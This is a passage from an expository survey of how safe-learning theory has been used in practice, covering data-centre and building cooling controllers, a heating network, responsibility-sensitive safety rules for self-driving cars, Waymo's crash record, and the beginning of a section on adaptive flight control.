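For the fan, let a be the fan speed minus the speed that would hold the temperature steady. Suppose each unit below that steady speed warms the room by 0.2 °C over the next minute, so g = −0.2. The room is at 26.5 °C, and the owner has set a cautious limit of 26.8 °C. If the learner's action is a = −2, the room would reach 26.9 °C, which is 0.1 °C over the limit. The formula gives k = 0.1/0.04 = 2.5, so the filter changes a to −1.5, and the predicted temperature is exactly 26.8 °C.

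The team tested this on four simulated tasks in which a ball or a spaceship had to reach a target without touching the walls. With the filter, the learner broke no limits in ten training runs on each task. Penalties for going near the walls did not prevent violations at any setting the team tried.

Cooling motivated this work, but the experiments did not test it. The proof covers only the correction formula and assumes that the prediction is right and that at most one limit matters at a time. Nothing bounds the network's prediction error, and on a server floor with dozens of sensors, several temperatures could approach their limits together. The count of zero violations also excludes an initial phase in which the team gathered data with random actions and ended an episode whenever the object hit a wall.

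Dalal and colleagues defend that phase by comparing it with industrial practice. They write that an efficient controller in a production system often has a conservative backup, which takes over when the system nears a limit. Simplex formalises this arrangement. Dalal and colleagues suggest that one benefit of their filter would be to make these takeovers rarer. On this account, the filter would save operators some money on a safety mechanism they already had.

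### Three hours on a live server floor

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a live experiment on one floor of a large Google data centre. The floor had many dozens of air-handling units, each with a fan and a water valve. Conventional controllers ran each unit separately, and engineers had tuned them by hand. Setting up a new floor's controls this way typically takes weeks.

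The team started with a model that predicted no change in anything, whatever the controls did. To improve it, they let every fan speed and valve opening wander at random, following one rule:

u[t+1] = max(u_min, min(u_max, u[t] + v)), with v drawn evenly between −Δ and Δ

Suppose a fan's speed must stay between 4 and 9 and may change by at most 0.5 per step. From 6, a random change of −0.3 takes it to 5.7. From 4.2, a random change of −0.4 would take it to 3.8, so the rule sets it to 4 instead. The range came from historical data, and the cap on each change protected the hardware from wear. After three hours the team had a usable linear model.

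The rule does not refer to temperature. Records show that each setting in the range had occurred in normal operation, but not that every combination had. The rule also does not stop all the fans from drifting to their minimum together, though the size of the floor makes this very unlikely. In the team's model, the temperature at a given spot depends directly on about six nearby units. If each fan independently spends a tenth of its time in the lowest tenth of its range, all six will be in that lowest tenth at once about a millionth of the time. This is a reasonable argument for safety, but Lazic and colleagues do not make it, and it would fail for a small room with two fans.

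Once the model was ready, the controller used it to plan, a method called model-predictive control. Every 30 seconds it simulated the effect of many possible settings, chose the best-scoring plan, carried out the first step and planned again. The plan had to stay within the range and the cap on changes, but temperature and air pressure had only target values, with a penalty for missing them.

The team compared three ways of getting data for the model, and ran a controller based on each for about a day. They scored the controllers on a combined measure of fan power and water use, where lower is better. The controller based on three hours of random exploration averaged 110.2. The one based on a week of records from the old controllers, 56 times as much data, averaged 117.9. The one based on three hours of data from a controller that always took the action that seemed best averaged 140.4. The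 old records were less informative because the old controllers had kept conditions on the floor so steady. These figures cover only the periods when temperature and pressure were close to target. Server loads were similar in the three tests, but the incoming water was somewhat warmer in the last one.

A second test gave the learned controller the same kind of temperature target as the existing ones:

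| Temperature of incoming water | Server load | Existing controllers | Learned controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20.5 °C | Up to 70% | 95.3 | 106.4 |
| Above 20.5 °C | Up to 70% | 107.9 | 104.9 |
| Up to 20.5 °C | Above 70% | 170.3 | 130.5 |
| Above 20.5 °C | Above 70% | 187.8 | 128.7 |
| All conditions | All conditions | 142.2 | 116.7 |

The learned controller cut costs by 6% with the same target and by about 9% when it regulated the air in front of the servers directly. The test compared one day of learned control with one week of the old system, and Lazic and colleagues say a precise figure would need longer experiments.

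Lazic and colleagues neither mention nor cite the 2017 method, although Tyler Lu, Craig Boutilier and Binz Roy co-wrote both papers and Lazic is thanked in the earlier one for useful discussions. In the live experiment, they did not compute a confidence ball or check worst-case sequences. They did use a linear model and deliberately vary actions, and they advise anyone without historical data to start with a conservative range and expand it gradually, which is the basic idea of the 2017 method.

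This case is best graded as design influence, because the theoretical and practical work share authors. The influence may have run the other way, from the practical project to the theory, since the 2017 experiments already used a model derived from Google's cooling system. The method may have been left out because the records already supplied a range that the engineers trusted, so the theorem had little to add. A lack of data was probably not the reason, since three hours contain 360 steps, and 50 similar units would supply 18,000 examples, close to the 20,000 in the earlier simulation.

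### Eight safeguards

A separate system controlled the larger equipment that chills the water. In 2016, Google and DeepMind built a tool that recommended settings to data-centre staff. The staff found the recommendations took too much effort to carry out, and asked whether the software could act on its own. In August 2018, Gamble and Gao announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the software was now doing so in several Google data centres.

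Every five minutes the system takes readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use, and the software chooses the combination that promises the lowest use within a set of safety constraints. Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. Two of them screen actions in advance:

- The software discards any action whose effect it is unsure about.
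- It checks the chosen action against the operators' list of constraints, and the local control system then checks it again against its own.

Two more watch the system as it runs:

- The cloud software and the physical plant stay in constant communication.
- A monitor looks continuously for violations of the constraints.

The other four deal with trouble:

- If the software does violate a constraint, the plant automatically switches to a neutral state.
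- The switch is gradual, to avoid a sudden change.
- Conventional rules stand ready to run the plant.
- Human operators can overrule the software at any time.

None of the eight is a theorem, and seven of them would work just as well with a controller written by a person. The exception, the estimate of uncertainty, resembles the pessimistic cost estimates in safe-learning theory, but the announcement cites no such work, so the case doesn't meet the standard for design influence. The company also limited the software to a narrower operating range and accepted smaller savings as a result.

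Energy use per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level when autonomous control began, and about 30% below it nine months later. Over those months, the number of training examples rose from around 12 million to over 80 million. Google plausibly attributes the improvement to the extra data. But Google compared the plant only with its own past, not with a similar plant under the old rules, so changes in weather or equipment could explain part of the difference.

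### What the controller can promise, and what it can only predict

The fullest description of such a system comes from a later project in which DeepMind and Google worked with Trane, a supplier of building controls, to run the chilled-water plants of a university and of a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) say in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* that their core algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centres.

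The controllers had to satisfy limits on actions and limits on outcomes. A controller can check a limit on actions, such as "never run the fan below speed 3", by arithmetic before acting, and can meet it in any weather. Whether it meets a limit on outcomes, such as "never let the room reach 27 °C", depends on the weather, the load and the condition of the equipment. The theory exists largely to turn limits on outcomes into limits on actions. Lu and colleagues translate a temperature limit into a region of permitted fan and valve settings, and Dalal and colleagues translate it into a correction to the next action.

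Luo and colleagues had 59 limits on actions and 24 on outcomes. Every five minutes their controller did the following:

1. Generate up to 100,000 combinations of settings, all of which satisfy the 59 limits on actions.
2. For each combination, use ten neural networks to predict energy use and the highest or lowest value that each restricted sensor will show over the next 15 minutes.
3. Discard the combination unless μ + ασ ≤ u for every upper limit u, where μ is the average of the ten predictions and σ is their standard deviation. Lower limits work the same way in reverse.
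4. Usually, choose the remaining combination with the lowest cautious estimate of energy use. In 5% of cases, choose at random, with a preference for combinations that look cheap but uncertain.
5. If no combination remains, hand control back to the building's ordinary rules.

For example, if the chilled water has an upper limit of 45 °F and the networks' predictions average 44.2 °F with a standard deviation of 0.5 °F, the sum is 44.7 °F and the system keeps the action. If the predictions average 44.6 °F with the same standard deviation, the sum is 45.1 °F and the system rejects it.

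The team set α to 1. If prediction errors followed a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, an action that only just passed would have a 16% chance of breaking the limit, the same as at the edge of the safe region in the Swiss accelerator. But σ measures how much the ten networks disagree, and networks trained on the same data can agree and be wrong. This problem arose in practice because many settings had hardly ever changed in the historical records. Early networks learned to ignore the actions, so they gave nearly the same prediction for a safe action as for a dangerous one. The team found the fault by testing whether predictions changed in the direction that engineers expected, then retrained the networks with fewer inputs and only on data from the learned controller.

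The controller's actions always stayed within their limits. For the limits on outcomes, Luo and colleagues found a hard constraint "impossible to guarantee", and designed the controller to satisfy them if its predictions were correct. The buildings' managers found some small violations acceptable. The controller kept to the outcome limits most of the time, at a rate comparable to the existing rules, which also led to some violations. The building's control system could modify an unsafe command, and it took over if a violation exceeded a tolerance.

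The energy savings were 9% at one site and 13% at the other. These figures are better evidence than most of their kind because each test ran for three months, the learned controller and the existing rules alternated daily, and the team compared only hours with similar weather and load. Trane had also improved the existing rules before testing began.

Writing down the constraints took a lot of work. The managers could look at a situation and say whether it was acceptable, but had never needed to list every limit in advance. One limit compared a temperature with a nested formula of minimums and maximums over six other quantities. Sometimes the limits contradicted each other and left no permitted action. At other times the team noticed that the new limits forbade sensible actions under the existing rules, and relaxed those limits. A formal safety guarantee would have depended on the same list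 being complete and correct.

Even if a controller never breaks a limit on its actions, the limit protects an outcome only while those actions affect the outcome in the same way. At one site, a sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which produced 45 °F water in the pipe, the warmest allowed. A fixed cap of 45 °F on the setting would have wasted energy by overcooling the water. If the chiller sensor had instead read 2 °F lower than the pipe sensor, the same cap would have allowed 47 °F water into the pipe, even though the controller obeyed every limit on its actions.

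By the adoption test, this is at most design influence. Luo and colleagues state a constrained problem and use a filter that is pessimistic about uncertainty, but they cite neither Lu and colleagues nor Dalal and colleagues, even though Cosmin Paduraru co-wrote both their paper and the DeepMind paper on the filter. Dalal and colleagues note in the DeepMind paper that, for a finite list of actions, an engineer can simply train a classifier on old data and remove the unsafe ones. Luo and colleagues turned their 2022 controller's continuous settings into a finite list and did almost exactly that, which may explain why they didn't use the DeepMind method.

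Researchers have not agreed on whether Google's data-centre system counts as reinforcement learning. Lu and colleagues cite Google's early work on pumps, chillers and cooling towers as a success for reinforcement learning, and Dalal and colleagues list data-centre cooling among its industrial applications. Lazic and colleagues call the same early work "a machine learning approach", and Gamble and Gao never use the term "reinforcement learning". The doubt is understandable if the 2018 system worked like the later one described by Luo and colleagues, which predicts energy use over a short window and searches for the best action. Luo and colleagues argue that their system qualifies because it retrains each day on the results of its own decisions and so improves its policy step by step. The label matters little for safe exploration, since a system that makes a decision every five minutes and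 experiments with 5% of them runs about 14 experiments a day on an occupied building.

### Keeping the experiments away from the plant

Other operators have avoided learning on live equipment altogether. Meta explained in September 2024 that a policy learning this way might breach service requirements or let servers overheat, so it built a simulator from the physics of its buildings, including their geometry, materials and equipment. The learner starts from real past conditions, tries different airflow settings in the simulator, and trains on the ones that score best. A simulator can also cover weather missing from the records and newly opened buildings.

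The resulting policy has set the airflow in one of Meta's data-centre regions since 2021. It cut supply-fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4% on average, and temperatures stayed within specification in the data Meta shows. When Meta published this account, it was extending the method to its other existing data centres. No part of the method described is based on a safe-learning theorem.

None of these accounts establishes what the companies run in 2026. Gamble and Gao describe Google's system as of August 2018, Meta's post describes a rollout still in progress, and the tests with Trane were experiments, not a product launch.

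The longest record of whether violations occurred comes from China. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) controlled the cooling units in two server rooms of a commercial data centre that hosts a large video-sharing site. As in DeepThermal, the project Xianyuan Zhan had led at coal-fired power stations, the team trained the controller offline, this time on 15 to 20 months of records from each room.

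DeepThermal adjusted a multiplier to enforce a limit on expected cost. The cooling system dropped this and put a fixed penalty in the reward for each temperature sensor:

penalty = β ln(1 + e^(T − 25))

where T is the air temperature in front of the servers in °C and 25 is the operator's limit. Leaving out the weight β, the penalty is 0.13 at 23 °C, 0.69 at 25 °C and 2.1 at 27 °C. It begins before the limit and rises smoothly through it, so the learner keeps its distance, but nothing stops it from accepting a slightly warmer aisle in exchange for enough electricity. Ray and colleagues had warned that nobody can choose such penalties in advance. Here the choice seems to have mattered little. On a small test installation, multiplying the weight by 5 or 10 changed energy use only slightly and caused no violations. The team also tried a purpose-built safe offline algorithm there and reported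 that their own method outperformed it.

The operator provided the caution that the algorithm lacked by first letting the team control only 4 of the 10 or 11 cooling units in each room, while conventional controllers ran the rest. It then allowed 6, and finally all of them. Over more than 2,000 hours in 2024, Zhan and colleagues observed no violations, and the cooling units used 14 to 21% less energy relative to the servers' consumption. If violations occur independently, this record is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as one every four weeks. It is also less informative about full control, because the learned policy controlled only some of the units for many of those hours.

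The coal-plant system used a method without its guarantee, and its successor in the data centre moved further from the theory by using neither. The data-centre system has the better documented safety record, though the two plants are too different for a direct comparison. Its constraint is part of the reward, and its safety in practice came from the operator handing over control gradually.

Training in a simulator has its own drawback, as a heating network at the Technical University of Darmstadt shows. The network serves a research factory and has two engines that produce both heat and electricity, a gas boiler and two heat stores. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a controller that a team trained on a detailed simulation of the network. The team had calibrated the simulation against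 real measurements, and the simulated totals for electricity and gas were within 6% and 5% of the true values, respectively.

| | Simulation, 90 days: existing rules | Simulation: learned | Real network, 3 days: existing rules | Real network: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
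| CO₂ (grams per kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

The learned controller beat the existing rules on all four measures in simulation but on only one on the real network, where its water fell short of the required temperature by three times as much as under the rules. The real test lasted only three days and the runs began from different conditions, but it is clear enough that most of the controller's advantage in simulation did not carry over.

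As in the cooling plants, safety depended on treating limits on actions and limits on outcomes differently. The team enforced a limit on actions exactly, by removing any option that would stop an engine within three hours of starting it. For the main limit on outcomes, the temperature in a storage tank, they used a fallback controller: if the tank leaves the range of 45 to 85 °C during production, the old rules take over until it returns. Unlike Simplex, this controller takes over only after the tank has crossed the limit. The delay is acceptable because water at 44 °C is harmless. The grade is again design influence at most, because such overrides are older than the theory.

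The fallback kept the network running, but it could not make a policy trained on a slightly wrong model perform well. Lademann and colleagues plan to try training on recorded data next. They also think learning on the real network is feasible but would require methods for safe exploration.

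## Self-driving cars and formal rules for safe distance

A self-driving car has to deal with people who brake, swerve and make mistakes. If it is surrounded by traffic on a motorway, it can't avoid a collision when a neighbouring car drives into it, so no driving rules can guarantee that it will never be in one. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) therefore aimed to prove something narrower, that a car following their rules will never cause a collision. They called their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving technology.

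They wanted a proof because they thought test driving could never supply enough evidence. By their estimate, human driving leads to a fatal accident about once in a million hours, and the public will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Testing that claim would take about 30 billion miles, and the count would start again after every change to the planning software. A simulator wouldn't solve the problem, because one that predicts accidents correctly for one driving policy may be wrong about the next. (Alibaba's simulator, which misranked ten bidding policies, had this weakness.)

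### Five rules and a formula

RSS turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into five rules:

1. Do not hit the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Do not insist on the right of way if another driver fails to yield it.
4. Take care where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid any crash that you can avoid without causing another.

The first rule becomes a minimum following distance, calculated for the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car is still speeding up. Let v_rear and v_front be the two cars' speeds, ρ the rear car's response time, a its greatest acceleration during that time, b_rear its guaranteed minimum braking, and b_front the front car's hardest braking.

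- While responding, the rear car travels v_rear·ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_rear + aρ.
- It then needs (v_rear + aρ)²/(2·b_rear) to stop.
- The front car travels v_front²/(2·b_front) before it stops.

The rear car stays clear if the gap is at least as long as the extra distance it travels:

d = v_rear·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_rear + aρ)²/(2·b_rear) − v_front²/(2·b_front)

If the result is negative, d is zero. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² and b_front = 8 m/s².

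| | Rear car brakes at 4 m/s² | Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Travel during the response time | 15.25 m | 15.25 m |
| Braking distance of the rear car | 120.1 m | 80.1 m |
| Braking distance of the front car | 56.25 m | 56.25 m |
| Required gap | 79.1 m | 39.1 m |

The theorem holds for both columns, so which gap is safe depends on whether the car can actually brake at 6 m/s² on the road it is on. If its owner assumes 6 m/s² but the car can brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet surface, it keeps a gap of 39 m and in the worst case hits the car in front at about 18 m/s (64 km/h). Each gap should also be 11 m longer if the car in front can brake at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8.

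Choosing cautious figures lengthens the required distance and reduces the traffic a road can carry. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that drivers at 30 m/s commonly leave much less than 45 m, so other cars would probably move into the space if a car left 79 m. If every car left that much, a motorway lane of five-metre cars could carry about 1,300 an hour, compared with about 2,450 at the shorter distance. If b_front were infinite, the car would have to treat everything ahead as stationary.

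Mobileye replies that regulators should set the figures, because the figures determine what each driver may assume about the others. They could differ between robots and people, and between dry, wet and icy roads. This division of labour is sensible, but it means the proof doesn't cover the hardest safety decision, which is how to choose the figures.

### Icy hills and unknown brakes

The most detailed public examination of the formula comes from a project funded by Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) confirmed the formula for ordinary situations but found that it can fail when the rear car has the better brakes. The formula compares where the two cars stop, which works if the rear car has the weaker brakes, as the original proof assumes. If the rear car has the better brakes, the cars can touch while braking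 even though the rear car's calculated stopping point is behind the other's.

For example, if the front car brakes at no more than 4 m/s² and the rear car at 8 m/s², with the other figures as before, the rear car needs a gap of about 1.9 m. It gains 0.75 m during its response time and another 1.1 m before its stronger brakes bring its speed down to the front car's. The original formula gives a safe distance of zero. Koopman and colleagues supply a corrected formula that covers this case.

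Their larger worry is that nobody knows the inputs. The front car's braking ability depends on its tyres, its brakes and the strength of the driver's leg. The rear car's brakes may be hot, wet or worn. The two cars may follow slightly different paths, so that one brakes on cleared road and the other on ice. At 25 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, the required distance ranges from 1.4 m to 727 m depending on the assumed braking of the two cars, with the largest figure for a car on ice behind one with excellent grip. A single worst-case setting would therefore be useless on a dry summer road.

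Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow sets, such as a flat, dry motorway at 54 to 56 mph or a hill with patches of ice. Engineers would prove that the distance is safe within each set, and the car would estimate which set it was in. If frost was forecast, the car could switch to a more cautious set before reaching a bridge. This reduces needless caution and lets engineers test each set on a track. The proof holds only if the car has picked the right set, and they acknowledge that this remains a matter of probability.

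### No collision for which the car is to blame

The proof of the car-following rule covers one dangerous period at a time. The cars start at a safe distance, and they cannot collide while the distance stays safe. When the distance first becomes unsafe, the rear car must make a "proper response". For ρ seconds it may still accelerate at up to a, and then it must brake at b_rear or harder until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. The safe-distance formula leaves just enough room for this response, so the dangerous period ends without a crash, and the same argument applies to the next one.

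The rules for sideways movement are much the same. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthways and sideways, and whichever distance became unsafe last determines the response. For example, if a car in the next lane drifts too close, both cars must stop moving towards each other. A car calculates a limit separately for every other road user and obeys the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose the definitions so that these limits never contradict one another.

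"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" proves that no collisions can occur if all road users follow its rules. For a single self-driving car among human drivers, the guarantee is weaker. The car will not be to blame for a collision, provided that others behave within the assumed limits, its own brakes and software work, and its sensors report the scene correctly.

A car can be in a serious crash without being to blame under RSS. Suppose the car in front swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary vehicle. On the figures above, a car following 39 m behind needs 95 m to stop. It must brake, and swerve if it safely can, but it may still hit the stationary vehicle at high speed. RSS doesn't hold it responsible, because it was entitled to assume that the car in front was also keeping a safe distance. The driver in front broke the rules but wasn't in the collision. Similarly,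 RSS doesn't hold a car responsible for hitting a pedestrian who steps out against a red light when the car is already too close to stop. Many courts might agree, but a city trying to reduce deaths would want to count these crashes too.

### When the car sees the road wrongly

*Certified Control* (2021), which proposes a different safety architecture, points out that RSS and similar proofs cover planning and control but, like the filters on robots, assume that some other mechanism ensures correct perception. In its design, the perception system would have to give a separate safety monitor evidence for what it reports. The paper also concedes that nobody is sure which properties of a perception system to verify.

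Mobileye had anticipated the problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that a sensing mistake can still lead to a crash that is the car's fault, and they aim for no more than one such mistake in a billion hours. Testing a single system to that standard would take a billion hours of driving. They propose three separate systems, based for example on cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), and a majority vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each system makes a given type of dangerous mistake with probability at most p per hour, the probability that the vote goes wrong is at most

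6cp²

where c measures how far the systems tend to fail together. If failures are independent, c is 1. With p = 1/100,000, the bound is then 0.6 mistakes per billion hours, which meets the target. Each system needs only about 100,000 hours of test data.

The weak point is c, which measures how many times more often two systems fail together than independent systems would. If c is 100, the bound becomes 60 mistakes per billion hours. A test of 100,000 hours can't show whether c is that high, because even then a given pair would fail together only once in 100 million hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue for near-independence from the physics of the sensors. They say that in fog a camera tends to miss objects, while lidar tends to report objects that aren't there. That is plausible, but it is an engineering judgement, and the reduction in test data depends on it.

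### A learned driver inside fixed rules

RSS has no requirements for how a car learns to drive. In Mobileye's 2017 design, the car chooses every tenth of a second among roughly 10,000 combinations of goals, such as following one car at a distance of two seconds or overtaking another before an exit. A function scores the options, and machine learning can improve it where a simple calculation covers too short a time ahead. The safety rules then limit the acceleration and steering that the car may command.

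The RSS proof therefore assumes nothing about the learned function and would also hold for a hand-written policy. It offers no assurance about the learning, which may fail to converge or may produce a car that brakes when there is no hazard. If the rules are active while a car learns on the road, they limit its commands only as a run-time filter would. Like the Simplex architecture, RSS keeps the safety guarantee independent of the main controller. Its calculation resembles the one for the separation distance that protects workers near industrial robots, but RSS has to make assumptions about other road users, whereas a factory can measure its own robot.

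### From a formula to a list of assumptions

Koopman and colleagues, one of whom worked for Intel, reported that Mobileye's test fleet of fully automated cars was using RSS by 2019. Under the adoption test, the fleet used the method without its guarantee, because nobody could check the braking limits of every car it might follow. There is less evidence about the vehicles that Mobileye's customers drive today.

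Other organisations took up the rules. Mobileye reports that the Chinese technology company Baidu demonstrated the first open-source implementation at the CES trade show in 2019, and Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS* describes it as part of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving platform. A conference paper from the same year, cited in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, presented a C++ library of RSS code. The parts supplier Valeo agreed to collaborate on standards. A research institute in Arizona proposed ways to score real driving by RSS distances, and a Chinese standards body approved a proposal to base a national standard on the rules. These are signs of interest, but code in a public platform does not necessarily run in cars that carry passengers, and approval of a proposal is an early step towards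 a standard.

The most important attempt to make RSS a shared industry standard was at IEEE, a professional body that writes technical standards. Jack Weast of Intel, a co-author of the 2019 analysis, chaired the group, and its members included Uber, Google and NVIDIA. The project was originally titled "A Formal Model for Safety Considerations in Automated Vehicle Decision Making". When IEEE published the standard in April 2022, as IEEE 2846-2022, the title referred to "assumptions" instead of a formal model.

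The standard's content changed along with its title. In a status report on the draft, IEEE (2021) describes a review of several formal models, including RSS and a rival from NVIDIA. The working group listed what any such model should assume about other road users, such as their speed, heading, braking ability and response time. According to the group's page, IEEE's *WG*, the binding part of the final standard defines the minimum assumptions that developers "shall" consider in each of a set of driving scenarios. The comparison of models and the worked examples are included only for information. The standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and it does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

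So a developer must consider how hard the car in front might brake, but doesn't have to use Mobileye's formula. The standard's stated scope doesn't set the figures either, though a companion document, IEEE 3321-2024, gives guidance on finding suitable values for the assumptions. Both columns in the worked example include the same properties of the car in front, so a developer could apparently follow the standard with a gap of 79 m or 39 m. Mobileye had hoped regulators would set the figures, but they have not done so through this standard.

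IEEE 2846 is best graded as design influence. The evidence for the link is unusually good because Weast, who led the committee, was also Mobileye's vice-president for automated vehicle standards. Weast stepped down in 2022, and Francesca Favaro of Waymo, a company with a different approach, became acting chair (IEEE, 2022).

### What the other certificates cover

Several other standards apply to self-driving cars, and it's easy to mistake compliance with one of them for proof that a car drives safely.

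| Standard or regulation | What it addresses | What it does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | That fault-free software makes safe decisions |
| ISO 21448 | Unsafe situations that arise without any fault | That the developer has found all of them |
| ISO 21434 | Protection against cyberattack | Anything about ordinary driving decisions |
| IEEE 2846-2022 | Assumptions about other road users | That the assumptions hold, or that the car sees correctly |
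| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, rules on safety management | The developer's processes and responsibilities | That the car avoids a given type of crash |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a car with flawless electronics can still crash if its decisions are bad. Developers following ISO 21448 search for unknown dangers and try to reduce their number, a process with no natural end.

The last row covers an approval from March 2026, when the German testing organisation TÜV SÜD formally recommended Mobileye's safety management system for level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves within set conditions without a human ready to take over. Mobileye (2026) describes a year-long review of its processes, policies and assignment of responsibility for safety. Such a review can reveal, for example, that nobody is in charge of investigating near misses, a kind of failure that has contributed to real accidents.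 But it does not prove how the vehicles will behave on the road. Although the announcement's title says that TÜV SÜD "certifies Mobileye's AV safety approach", the text does not mention RSS.

### Two drivers in one Mercedes

The chip maker NVIDIA pairs a learned driving system with a rule-based one in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. The learned system is "end-to-end", meaning that it turns sensor data into a planned path with no hand-written driving logic in between. NVIDIA says that this system does the core driving, while a parallel "classical safety stack" adds redundancy and guardrails. The car is classed as level 2, so a human driver must supervise it and remains responsible, providing a third layer of protection that a robotaxi lacks.

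Kani, NVIDIA's head of automotive, lists the outside assessments in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*. TÜV SÜD certified NVIDIA's cybersecurity process. TÜV Rheinland assessed the driving software against United Nations safety requirements for complex electronic systems. Euro NCAP, which crash-tests cars and scores their driver assistance, named the CLA its best performer of 2025. These assessments are useful evidence of quality, but none is a formal proof of what the classical stack will prevent. Neither of NVIDIA's two accounts of the CLA explains what happens when the stacks disagree, or exactly which limits the classical stack enforces.

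NVIDIA has published a theorem about a layer of this kind. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) defines a "claimed set" for each road user, the region of space and time it could sweep through if it started to brake now. The set allows for any braking between a required minimum and a physical maximum. If all road users begin to brake before any two claimed sets overlap, the sets stop growing and no collision can follow. The layer can check the output of any driving software.

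NVIDIA's rule is close to RSS, and Tom's Hardware reports that Mobileye's chief executive accused the company of copying it. But NVIDIA's rule treats steering and braking together, so a car can edge diagonally into a crowded lane at low speed. Nistér and colleagues argue that a rule that sets separate lengthways and sideways distances, as RSS does, would forbid this. They also leave out an explicit response time and expect each road user to allow for its own delays. Like RSS, the theorem rules out only collisions that the car would help to cause.

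Neither of NVIDIA's accounts of the CLA mentions the Safety Force Field, so no theorem about that car's safety stack is public. Some influence is likely because the Safety Force Field and the safety stack both come from NVIDIA, but without a statement from the designers, the case falls just short of design influence. NVIDIA announced the same two-stack design for the Mercedes S-Class in January 2026, and its *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes a similar pairing of its newer Alpamayo driving model with independent safety checks.

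### Waymo's miles

Waymo, whose robotaxi service has the largest published record considered here, bases its safety claim on a different kind of evidence, presented in a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo says it uses the methods in its safety case to decide whether its software is ready for the road, and checks that decision afterwards against crash data.

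By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, adjusting for where its cars drive most.

| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |

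The first row represents about three serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers. Waymo made these comparisons itself, but it used crash reports that US law requires and published the list so others can repeat the work. For the last row, it raised the human figure because about 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. The human figures exclude motorways, where RSS would require its longest gaps.

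Waymo counts every crash in which its car is hit or hits something, whoever was at fault, so its record includes the crashes caused by other drivers that the RSS theorem leaves out. At junctions, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. In crashes where one vehicle ran into the back of another, they had 88 where human drivers would have had 169, a much smaller improvement. The published totals don't show how often the Waymo car was the one in front, but no formula for its own following distance can prevent another vehicle from hitting it from behind.

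Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues called attempts to guarantee safety by piling up miles "naive at best". They are still right about their own target, since 271 million miles is less than 1% of the 30 billion they thought necessary. But the miles are enough to show clearly whether the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, and that result covers perception, planning and brakes together. Their objection about software updates also has some force. Waymo had driven only its first million miles without a human driver by early 2023, so the 271 million miles mix several years of software, and a new version could be worse than the average.

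Waymo also had to decide to remove the human driver before it had any such record. Waymo (2023) counted two collisions serious enough for a police report in that first million miles. With only two events, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.2 to 7 per million miles, so the count could hardly have justified the decision. The company also cited reconstructions of fatal crashes and tests of how well its software avoids collisions. In later updates, Waymo added that the software goes through a safety review that considers more than crash data.

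A company that put a learned driver on the road without a rule-based layer could build up the same kind of crash record. It would have to make the same first decision based only on simulation, track tests and supervised driving, and neither RSS nor the Safety Force Field would limit what its car could do.

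## Aircraft: adaptive control, collision avoidance and certification

Aviation was a likely place for theorems about learning controllers to matter. An aircraft maker has to satisfy a regulator before the first passenger boards, whereas Waymo built up its evidence by carrying passengers. Flight-control engineers have also relied on mathematical stability analysis for decades.

### A controller that hunts for its own limit

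A tail surface that turns an aircraft sharply in dense air has almost no effect at 200,000 feet. The controller's gain is how far it moves the surface per unit of error. If the air pushes ten times harder on the tail, the same movement has ten times the effect, so the gain should fall to about a tenth. In adaptive control, the controller adjusts parameters such as the gain itself during flight. This is a modest form of learning, since engineers fix the controller's structure and it fits only a few parameters.

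The X-15, a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968, gave the idea its hardest early test. One of the three aircraft carried an adaptive system, the MH-96. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how it worked:

1. A simple model turns the pilot's stick movement into the rate of pitch or roll that the aircraft ought to have.
2. The system compares this with the actual rate and moves the control surfaces by the difference times the gain.
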